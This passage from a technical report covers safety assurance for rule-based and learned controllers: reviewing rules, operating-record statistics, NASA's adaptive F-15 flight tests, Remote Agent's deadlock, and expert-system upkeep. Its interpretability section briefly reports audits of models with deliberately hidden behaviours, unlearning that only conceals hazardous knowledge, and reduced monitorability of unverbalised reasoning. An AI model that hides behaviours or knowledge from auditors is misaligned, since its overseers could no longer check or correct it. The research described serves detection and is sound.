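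The chosen package lists methods in order, the qualifications that the reviewers need, and the criteria for accepting the system, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. Step-by-step procedures explain 11 of the most important or least familiar methods. The package sets the methods much as a safety integrity level determines which methods a developer must use, and it gives an outside assessor something definite to inspect.

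Validation scenarios followed these checks. They are realistic tests of the whole system in situations known to be difficult. In their volume on scenarios, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller surveyed 39 validations of nuclear software and found no standard for the number or kind of scenarios to use. They ranked data from real plants first among the possible sources and data from test facilities second.

Mirsky and colleagues tried their rules for selecting test scenarios on two expert systems. One, for boiling water reactors, tracked emergency procedures, and a plant in Taiwan had installed a version of it. The other helped staff at the NRC's emergency operations centre judge the state of a pressurised water reactor. The rules worked, but an experienced nuclear engineer still had to make the final choice of scenarios. Mirsky and colleagues noted that the same scenarios would suit conventional software,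 since they test what a system does regardless of how it works inside.

### An experiment on reading rules

The programme also tested whether people find the faults in rules that they can read. SAIC believed this was the first behavioural experiment on any kind of verification or validation. The researchers planted faults in the knowledge bases of two real nuclear expert systems, one that tracked emergency procedures and one that assessed reactor safety. Over three days, 20 people from three electricity companies, the NRC's training centre, a university and two contractors examined the knowledge bases.

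Ten people worked on each system, applying four methods in turn. For some methods, they traced the system's written requirements to the rules meant to meet them. For others, they inspected the rules directly for particular kinds of error. Half of each group worked by hand, and the other half also received the results of automated checks. Some of these results came from VERITE, an improved version of COVER, and others came from MetaCheck, a simulated tool that used additional engineering information about the systems.

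According to Preece's summary, participants with tools found almost twice as many faults as those without, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. VERITE users found 59% of the planted faults and MetaCheck users found 69%, so participants working by hand must have found about a third.

The experiment was small, with five people for each combination of system and working method, and it did not compare reading with running the system on test cases. It is still the best evidence here on whether readable rules are safe rules, and it counts against that claim. The participants had experience in nuclear engineering or software and knew they were looking for faults, yet without tools they missed most of them. SAIC found that MetaCheck was the most effective tool. It had information from outside the rule base, so this is what one would expect from Rushby's argument about causal models.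 But no such tool existed yet, and people using its simulated results still missed nearly a third of the faults.

### Checking a learned model

Some learned models are as readable as rules. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input by a single weight and adds up the results, so anyone can read it. Rushby describes a study of hailstorm forecasting that compared an expert system with seven linear models, each fitted to the judgements of a different human forecaster. Six of the seven models outperformed the expert system on 75 storms. On a larger set of 453 cases, the expert system did better than all seven, though a model fitted to the actual outcomes of the 75 storms came very close.

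A neural network has too many weights for this, and static checks for rules do not transfer to it directly. Suppose that in the training records for the cooling pump, half the operators ran the pump at full speed when the machine was hot and the coolant low, and the other half stopped it. A network trained to minimise the squared difference from these examples would learn to run the pump at half speed, which no operator chose, and its output would not show that the records conflict.

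Missing cases are just as hard to see, because the network gives a command for every reading, including readings unlike any in its training. Engineers can instead look for gaps in the training data, although filling those gaps does not ensure that the examples are correct. The adviser's two readings have only four combinations to cover, but ten inputs with ten levels each have ten billion, and a million examples can cover at most 0.01% of them.

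Circular chains can occur in an agent that reads its own earlier output, because it may treat an early mistake as evidence for a later conclusion. Such chains cannot occur inside a network whose signals only move forward.

Rushby's minimum requirement is the idea that carries over best to neural networks. Engineers might require that the network never run the pump when the coolant level is below 10%, and a solver could search the full range of readings for a violation. Someone has to state the requirement in numbers, and the network has to be small enough for the solver to handle, just as it must be small enough for a stability proof.

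### Reading neurons

Interpretability researchers try to make larger networks readable by working out what happens inside them. An obvious place to start is the neuron, a unit that responds to certain patterns. In a language model, a neuron then adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state, scaled by how strongly it responds.

For years, most researchers considered this approach hopeless, because many neurons responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained other models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts, and studied those models instead.

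In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. When he and his colleagues first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After the network's design was improved, with its size and training data unchanged, they could easily interpret 99–100% of them. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative responses are counted separately.

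Other work supports parts of this claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron activated for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributed the name "John".

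*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, adds evidence that only a few neurons matter at a time. For each token (a word or part of a word), the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer and switched off the rest. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

That figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed grew, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, a person has more of them to read as models grow.

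### From the parts to the whole

Each rule of the cooling adviser is easy to read, but the adviser's contradiction involves five rules together. A language model poses the same problem on a much larger scale. If 99% of neuron descriptions are right and a prediction depends on 320 neurons, about three of those descriptions will be wrong on average. Most of these errors may not matter, but an assessor cannot tell in advance which ones do.

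A description that matches a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may still fail on unfamiliar input. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that researchers originally wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations.

One way to avoid inspecting the model's many neurons one by one is to describe its internal state as a whole. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to write such descriptions in plain language. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of neurons, but they come from another learned system, so somebody has to check them too.

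Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its aims. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, but now gives more attention to research that could help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less.

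Reading parts of a network can help with this work even if nobody can predict how the whole network will behave. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, but generally better than a keyword search.

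Correcting a fault is harder than finding it. When Assilian traced the steam engine's slow response to one rule, he could delete the rule. Shone and Dunlap examined methods for making a language model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

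## Operating records and the requirement that a system stay unchanged

An operating record of ten years without a dangerous failure counts in a controller's favour, even if engineers have not examined its rules or weights. Safety engineers call equipment they accept on this basis "proven in use". The record has to be long, though, and it counts only for the version that was running, which is a problem for any controller that keeps learning.

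### What counts as proven in use

The 2000 text of IEC 61508-7, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, sets out when a software module's history can justify trusting it. The module's specification must not have changed. It must have been in use for at least a year, in different applications, without any safety-related failure, and its rate of other failures must be below a stated limit. Engineers must also know which situations the module has handled and how often.

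The pattern of demands matters because a fault may appear only in certain situations. For example, a shutdown program might mishandle half of the demands that arrive while a sensor is faulty. At a plant where 1 demand in 1,000 arrives during a sensor fault, the program fails on average once in 2,000 demands and has an 86% chance of handling 300 in a row correctly. At a plant with older sensors, where 1 demand in 5 arrives during a sensor fault, the same program fails on average once in 10 demands.

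The standard gives the example of the self-test routine that many controllers use to look for broken hardware. If no hardware broke during the operating period, the routine never had to detect anything, so years of service are no evidence that it would detect a fault.

Anyone who relies on an operating record must document the exact version of the hardware and software, the users, the operating time, and the procedures for detecting and registering failures. Without those procedures, a record that shows no failures may only mean that nobody reported them. According to the standard, even a record documented this way will be sufficient by itself only in rare cases.

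### How many runs without a failure

Under the standard, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes 300 runs, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence takes 690,000. Both figures come from the same short calculation.

If a program fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A program that fails on average once in 100 runs would complete 300 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. "95% confidence" here refers to this result, not to a 95% chance that the program is good enough.

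To find *n* for other cases, let α be the accepted chance that a bad program passes, and set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*n* ≈ −ln α ÷ *p*

| Failure rate to rule out (*p*) | Confidence | α | −ln α | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.91 | 691,000 |

The standard rounds the last figure down to 690,000. The formula applies only if the record contains no failures. With one failure, the first claim would need about 474 runs.

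For equipment that works continuously, operating experience is measured in hours instead of runs. An annex to the standard lists the failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence to meet the strict end of each safety integrity level: 3 million for SIL 1, 30 million for SIL 2, 300 million for SIL 3 and 3 billion for SIL 4. By 1995, ELEKTRA's installations had not reached the 3 million hours needed for SIL 1.

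The annex allows engineers to add up hours from several sites if the pattern of use is similar, every site reports failures effectively, and the software version is identical. The last condition follows from the formula, which uses the same *p* for every run. When a programmer corrects a fault, *p* changes. It probably falls, but the count has to start again from zero because the correction may introduce a new fault that was not present in the earlier runs.

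### Why testing cannot reach the strictest levels

Two papers from 1993 describe the limits of this reasoning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

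They also examined a possible shortcut, the "reliability growth model". Programmers normally correct each fault they find, and the model estimates the latest version's reliability by extrapolating from the improvement so far. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections. But each remaining fault appears more rarely than the one before, and at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

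The results are less hopeless for slow systems. Butler and Finelli's expected test time is

*RKt* ÷ *P*

where *R* is the time needed to test one input, *K* is the number of inputs per hour of operation, *t* is the length of the mission and *P* is the permitted probability of failure. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system with ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years, but one with a single input per day needs only 1.3 years. The cement kiln controller, which compared its inputs with the nine situations every 10 minutes, would need about 190 years on one computer, or ten weeks on a thousand.

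Even now that computing is cheap, the same argument is hard to apply to fast systems. If each test took a ten-thousandth of a second and 10,000 computers shared the work, the 1.14 million years would shrink to six weeks. But the simulator would have to present every dangerous situation as often as real flights do, including situations that arise once in hundreds of millions of hours, and nobody has the data to confirm that it does. Another program would also have to check whether each answer was right, and that program could be wrong too.

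Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability required of critical software was often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve, and more often beyond what they could demonstrate. A Bayesian calculation, which updates an initial opinion as evidence arrives, shows how little a failure-free record can establish. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is exactly half. The same assessor would need a record of about a billion failure-free hours to put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion.

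Researchers later tried to ease this limit by counting evidence from before the system went into service, such as the quality of its design and checks. Suppose this evidence makes an assessor 90% sure that a program contains no dangerous fault. If there is a fault, it causes failures at an unknown rate λ, and the chance of *t* clean hours is e^(−λ*t*). After such a record, the chance of failure in the next hour is

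0.1λe^(−λ*t*) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1e^(−λ*t*))

A high λ would probably have caused a failure already, and a low one does little harm. The worst case is near λ = 1/*t*, which gives a chance of about 0.039/*t*. A record of 39 million hours is then enough for a chance of one in a billion. This is 25 times less than before, but one machine would still need about 4,500 years to accumulate it.

The result also depends heavily on the 90%, which is a judgement. Strigini points out that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong (*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a 2025 talk on work with Bishop and Povyakalo). Bishop accepts that the failure rates engineers can demonstrate by testing are not low enough for systems such as avionics (*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*). Littlewood calls the reliability levels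 that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest" (*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*).

### Neural networks that learn in flight

An adaptive controller may never stay the same for long enough to earn a record. NASA flew such a controller on a fighter aircraft.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of a technical report on AI and functional safety, traces NASA's experiments to an MD-11 airliner in the 1990s. The aircraft could land using only its engines for control, which would help a crew that had lost all its hydraulics. Ladkin writes that a neural network turned the pilot's commands into engine thrust and kept learning in flight. But according to NASA's own report, *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System*, software in the aircraft's existing computers combined the pilot's commands with measurements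 of the aircraft's motion to set the thrust. This is ordinary feedback control, and NASA's summary of the system includes no neural network, so Ladkin is probably mistaken about the MD-11.

Ladkin's other example, the Intelligent Flight Control System, did use neural networks. NASA began flying it in 2006 on a modified F-15, with a pilot on board, to test whether a controller could adapt to damage. To simulate damage, the engineers froze a stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch (nose up or down) and roll. They also simulated damage that made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small extra surfaces near the front, responded to the airflow.

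The conventional part of the controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate how the control surfaces should move, and corrected any difference between the desired and actual motion. Three neural networks, for roll, pitch and yaw (nose left or right), added further corrections. These networks were very small, although Ladkin describes networks of this kind as deep learning. Bosworth explains in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that each one essentially multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results. The pitch network had seven weights. Some strengthened or weakened the controller's existing reactions to errors, and another let it react to the angle of the airflow.

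The networks learned in flight. Beforehand, the engineers chose the inputs, the speed of learning and the largest value each weight could take. They also set dead zones, which are ranges of error too small to cause learning. To choose these, they flew fairly aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with an undamaged aircraft and set each threshold at 120% of the errors they saw. In flight, whenever an error exceeded its threshold, the controller adjusted the corresponding weight, up to 80 times a second. Test pilots trained the networks with a standard series of manoeuvres, including full rolls and tight turns.

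### Limits and disengagement rules

The networks ran on a research computer with no duplicate, so one fault could have produced any command. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the protection for a later version in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The aircraft's main flight computers, which had fourfold redundancy, monitored the networks and could return to the conventional control laws at any time.

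One monitor switched the networks off if the aircraft left a permitted range. The altitude had to stay between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, for example, and the speed between 0.55 and 0.95 times the speed of sound. There were also limits on angles, rates of turn and acceleration.

This was not enough against the fault the engineers feared most, a "hardover", in which the network suddenly commands a control surface to move as far as it can and stay there. In a simulated hardover, the monitor disengaged the network when the acceleration reached 6 g (six times normal gravity), but the aircraft was already pitching up, and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll, the monitor never reacted. Like MIT's reactor, the aircraft needed a check that acted before the limit was reached.

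The engineers added a "floating limiter", a window of permitted values that slowly follows the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, and the limiter then slows it down and stops the network from learning. If the command stays at the edge for more than 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the direction of motion, the conventional control laws take over. In the simulated pitch fault, this kept the peak acceleration to about 2.3 g.

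To check the limiter, the team simulated the manoeuvres planned for the flights and inserted a hardover at a different moment in each run. A 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs, one for every half second. If a simulated hardover took the load above 80% of the airframe's design limit, the engineers did not fly that test condition unless further analysis showed that their preset stick movements had contributed to the excess load. The limiter was sometimes too sensitive and disengaged a healthy network almost immediately.

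### What the flights found

Adaptation worked best when the simulated damage made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth measured the phase margin, the extra lag the control loop could tolerate before its oscillations stopped dying out.

| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
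| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

These figures describe the controller at one stage of its learning. Under the more severe damage, the weights did not settle but changed further with each new manoeuvre. When the pilot repeated one test at the −1.50 setting without resetting the network, one weight reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the pilot's commands more closely but had less margin against fast oscillations. Bosworth warns that further learning of this kind could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe. The network learned only from errors in the aircraft's motion and had no measurement of the margin it was reducing.

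Adaptation gave mixed results when the stabilator was frozen. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS)*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes tests in which two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Adaptation generally improved the pitch response. But at two of the three stabilator settings, one pilot ran into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep each other going. He rated the roll control 7 in both cases, compared with 3 or 4 for the same task without adaptation.

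Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to one weight in the pitch network. This weight reduced an unwanted link between roll commands and pitch, but made the roll response abnormal. A larger weight in the roll network would have corrected the roll response, but that weight hardly changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation.

The other pilot flew with the same simulated failures and had no oscillation. Because the two pilots moved the stick differently, the networks learned different weights, so one pilot's trouble-free flights were weak evidence about the controller the other was flying. The pilots were also learning. One pilot rated a frozen stabilator without adaptation 6 and 5 on his first attempt, but 3 and 3 on a later day.

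In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe the results of these early flights as promising for damage that reduces stability, but with little or no benefit when a control surface fails. Bosworth's slides on the flights report that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and that the safety monitors disengaged the network only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

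The designers also had a Lyapunov-type stability proof that the tracking errors and the weights would stay bounded, but a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft hard to fly.

The most useful safety evidence from such a programme concerns the parts that did not learn. The limiter and the conventional control laws stayed the same throughout a flight, so engineers could test them repeatedly and add up the results. Larson and colleagues describe configuration files that let the team change gains, limits and dead zones without recompiling the flight program. The team saved time by correcting some faults this way. But a controller with a new dead zone can behave differently even though its program is identical, so a record of the version tested has to identify the configuration files as well as the program.

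### Models that are frozen, retrained or updated remotely

Most learned models do not change in operation, because their developers freeze the weights after training. Such a model can accumulate an operating record like any other software. Ladkin notes that using statistics to evaluate safety-related software is controversial, but a large fleet can at least produce a lot of data.

Take 10,000 machines that run the same model day and night without a dangerous failure. The hours behind each version depend on how often the developer retrains it:

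| Retraining | Hours per version | Highest level the hours support at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 88 million | SIL 2 |
| Once a month | 7.3 million | SIL 1 |
| Once a week | 1.7 million | None |

Only the first row would also meet the standard's minimum of one year in service. Frequent retraining leaves less evidence that any particular version is safe, even though it may well improve the model.

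Engineers who hope to carry over part of the old record after a small change will find this easier with a rule base than with a neural network. If an engineer changes one of the nine cells in the kiln table, the commands stay the same in every situation that does not involve that cell. Retraining can alter most of a network's weights, so a few new examples of wet rails might change how a train controller brakes on dry rails. Engineers can replay old recordings through the new model and look for differences. But when the new model gives a different command, they can't tell from the recording what would have happened next, so they need a simulator or a new test.

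Remote updates add another problem because they can install a faulty version on every machine in one night. A developer can limit the damage by updating a few machines first and keeping the old version ready to restore. If 100 of the 10,000 machines run the new model for a week without a failure, they accumulate 16,800 hours. At 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about one in 5,600 hours, so the trial can catch faults that cause frequent failures but not those that cause rare ones.

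A supplier that runs a language model on its own computers may replace it without telling the machine's owner. If that happens, the owner cannot document which version was in use, and the earlier record loses its value. Even if the model stays fixed, the pattern of demands on a general-purpose agent changes whenever people find new uses for it or connect it to other software.

Requiring a full new approval for every change might lead developers to put off useful corrections. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. A change that follows the approved plan needs no new application. For devices that use AI, the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance to describe the intended changes, explain how they will develop, test and introduce them, and assess the risks.

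The plan replaces some of the missing operating record with evidence about the manufacturer's methods. This works best when tests can reveal most of what might go wrong, such as when a model that reads scans has to match diagnoses that doctors have confirmed. It is weaker for failures too rare to appear in any test, since each new version still starts with no hours of service.

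## Failures in use: missing knowledge, timing faults and upkeep

Service records show how systems fail as well as how often. Some rule-based systems lacked a suitable rule when an unforeseen situation arose, a weakness that AI researchers call brittleness. Some had timing faults, in which every instruction was correct but two ran in the wrong order. Many others worked well enough, but their owners stopped using them, partly because somebody had to keep the rules up to date.

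NASA's Remote Agent had both a timing fault and gaps in its knowledge. In May 1999 this program controlled Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test new technology. Controllers on Earth usually send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. They gave Remote Agent only goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, and it worked out the commands on board. One part of the program planned the activities, another part called the executive carried out the plan, and a third diagnosed faults. Remote Agent was more elaborate than most expert systems, but people had also written its knowledge by hand.

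### A deadlock in space

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. By 7 a.m. the next day it had failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. Its executive had stopped, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that the team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then ended the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete.

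Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the fault lay in how two of the executive's tasks took turns. Each task waited for a signal from the other, did its work and signalled back. A signal could arrive while a task was still busy, so a counter kept track of the signals sent. Before waiting, the task compared the counter with the last value it had stored and carried on working if the counter had changed. The table uses invented counter values to show how this precaution could fail.

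| Step | Task A | Task B | Counter of signals to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the counter with its stored value of 7 and finds no new signal | On hold | 7 |
| 2 | On hold, because the processor has switched to task B | Sends A a signal | 8 |
| 3 | On hold | Finds no new signal from A and stops to wait | 8 |
| 4 | Resumes and stops to wait, without checking the counter again | Waiting | 8 |

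Task A is now waiting for a signal that B has already sent, and B is waiting for one that A will never send. This is called a deadlock. The cause is a race condition, in which the result depends on which task acts first. A would have detected the change in the counter if B had sent its signal just before step 1, and the signal would have woken A if B had sent it just after step 4.

The remedy is a "critical section", which prevents the processor from switching tasks between the comparison and the wait. PAMELA, the language of ELEKTRA's checker, protected its updates in a similar way. Static rule checks would not have helped, because the mistake was not in a rule.

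The deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests on the ground. At 95% confidence, that record is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 100 hours, which would give a two-day experiment a 38% chance of failing. The calculation also assumes that the tests resembled the flight, but the testers did not control the order in which tasks ran. That order depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing.

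The team found the cause of the deadlock by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a correction. In about 10 hours overnight, they prepared and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the scenario but refused the correction because they thought the team had not tested it enough. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. On Friday, Remote Agent ran with the fault uncorrected and completed its objectives.

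The managers could accept this decision because a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, would disable Remote Agent completely.

### What model checking had found two years earlier

A test covers only the order in which the processor happens to run the tasks. A model checker is a program that checks every possible order. Two tasks of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, too many to check by hand.

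In April and May 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center applied the model checker SPIN to part of the executive. The executive kept a table of conditions that its tasks depended on, such as a camera being on or off, and a background task compared this table with the state of the spacecraft. SPIN found that a change could arrive after the background task had checked for changes and found none, but before it stopped to wait. The task would then miss a broken condition. The same mistake later caused the deadlock, and the researchers proposed the same remedy, a critical section.

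The researchers found five errors in all using SPIN, four of them timing errors and one that only made the program less efficient. Each search typically took half a second to 20 seconds, but the researchers first needed about 12 person-weeks to turn 3,000 lines of the program into a 500-line model. They relied on judgement to simplify the program and did not prove that the model kept all its errors, so a search that found nothing would not have shown that the program was free of timing errors.

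Havelund and colleagues explain that this work did not prevent the deadlock because its purpose was to evaluate model checking, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. Once the researchers had described the mistake, a reviewer could have looked for the same pattern in all new code, which would have taken less effort than model checking and might have prevented the deadlock.

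After the deadlock, the Ames researchers tried to find the fault over a weekend without help from the flight team. One group read the program and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled them and found the deadlock by Sunday. However, members of both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997 and knew the failure involved communication between two processes, so the 1997 search is better evidence that model checking can find unknown faults.

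Learned models differ in how prone they are to timing faults. A small network that controls a kiln does the same number of calculations for every command, so its response time is easier to predict than a rule engine's. Language-model agents that share files can run into the executive's problem. If one agent reads a file, a second agent changes it, and the first then saves its old version, the second agent's change is lost. Engineers can use a model checker on the conventional software that controls file access. As long as that software keeps the agents from writing at the same time, engineers do not have to predict what the agents will write.

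### Situations the authors did not foresee

Friday's flight exposed a gap in Remote Agent's knowledge. When it tried to start the ion engine, other software on the spacecraft failed to confirm that the engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up, but because its designers had not provided for this situation, its internal record no longer matched the real state of the spacecraft. The discrepancy did no harm, but it might have if a later activity had relied on the wrong part of the record.

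The planner had also proved brittle before the flight. Its testers assumed that turning the spacecraft towards a new target took at most 20 minutes, but some turns could take over an hour. NASA also shortened the experiment from six days to two, which removed the spare time between activities. Under these conditions, the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan.

The testers had chosen their cases so that every pair of parameter values appeared together in at least one test, which is a good way to find faults that depend on two values. One of the planner's problems depended on three: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. If each had ten possible values, 100 tests could cover every pair, but only 100 of the 1,000 combinations of all three. They would have a 90% chance of missing a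 fault that occurred in only one combination.

For the final tests, Nayak and colleagues used their knowledge of the planner to identify 25 moments at which the structure of a new plan would have to change. They tested 88 starting times at, near or between those moments and found two more bugs. The planner would still fail at about 0.5% of all possible starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for such a failure as well.

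The Finnish company Nokia had a system called CabCon that designed cables to meet customers' requirements. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) reports that customers needed such a wide range of cables that CabCon's rules could not produce good enough designs. Engineers also found it clumsy to correct the designs by hand, and CabCon never got beyond limited, mainly experimental use. A reactor operator has less time to notice missing advice than an engineer in a design office has to notice an unsuitable cable.

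A general-purpose language model would probably have fewer gaps like CabCon's, because its training text covers far more than any team could write down as rules. But its gaps are harder to locate, because nobody can list what it knows. Remote Agent's designers could list the equipment and faults they had modelled, and anything else was outside the system's knowledge.

Training can also cause a failure that hand-written rules did not have: the model can learn a misleading shortcut. Suppose that whenever operators see a kiln overheating, they switch on a fan and then cut the fuel. A network trained on their records may learn to cut the fuel when the fan is running. It will do well on other records from the same kiln, where the fan and the fuel cut always go together. But when the network takes over, nobody switches on the fan, so the network doesn't cut the fuel and the kiln overheats. An operator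 would not write the rule "if the fan is running, cut the fuel", knowing that the fan is a response to the heat, and if somebody did write it, a reviewer could read it and object.

### The work of keeping rules up to date

Rules also go out of date when the equipment or the business changes. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to work out which components each customer's computer needed. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it.

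Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on early commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. This happened because users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, the company's priorities had shifted, or the handover from development to maintenance had gone badly. Technical or economic failure did not seem to be the main cause.

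Larger counts of systems give less evidence about how many stayed in use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found 440 systems in use, but it relied on publications, and Nurminen and colleagues note that these usually describe prototypes or systems that have been running for only a short time.

Nurminen and colleagues studied eight Nokia systems that they had helped to build. They chose systems with long industrial use, so their sample leaves out systems that failed quickly. Even in this sample, some systems lasted only by relying less on automation.

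| System | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Designing radio circuits for mobile phones | The design rules proved too hard to maintain, but engineers kept the graphical interface |
| Nokia Planner | Scheduling projects | Users mostly arranged the activities by hand, and it became a graphical planning tool |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | It configured several hundred deliveries, until Nokia's business in fixed exchanges declined |
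| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans for a bank | Its few thousand rules were hard to check and maintain, but it remained in use for years |

A table in the IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990) lists several systems only as prototypes, demonstrators or studies. One British plant-monitoring project stopped at a feasibility study, which concluded that conventional software suited the data better. The table does not show how many of the other prototypes reached service.

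A later report, the IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), suggests one reason why a prototype might not be developed further. Typically, a single developer built it from conversations with an expert, without a separate design stage. This worked for small systems, but large ones were difficult to maintain without formal requirements. Some plants let their own staff enter rules to avoid depending on specialists, but the rule language was so complex and the quality checks so elaborate that the plant engineers became specialists in writing rules.

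In the same volume, Fandrich and Metzner of Siemens blame many failed projects on poor handling of uncertain knowledge. They were presenting a fuzzy expert system designed to solve that problem, so they had an interest in this explanation. Gill's survey is better evidence, though it covers commercial systems in general and not nuclear ones.

In safety-critical equipment, corrections must also be retested. As the Remote Agent flight approached, a board of senior engineers reviewed every proposed correction and rejected 18 of 66, including 6 of the last 10. One of the most realistic test computers could run only ten tests in four weeks, so the board often chose to keep a known bug rather than accept a correction that had received little testing. In those cases, the team planned the flight to avoid the bug.

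Developers update a learned model by collecting new examples and retraining it, without having to work out how a new rule will interact with 6,200 others. But somebody still has to notice that the old examples are out of date and check the new ones. The organisational problems that Gill found can also recur, since the people who understand the training data may leave, or a supplier may withdraw the model.

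### The question of accidents

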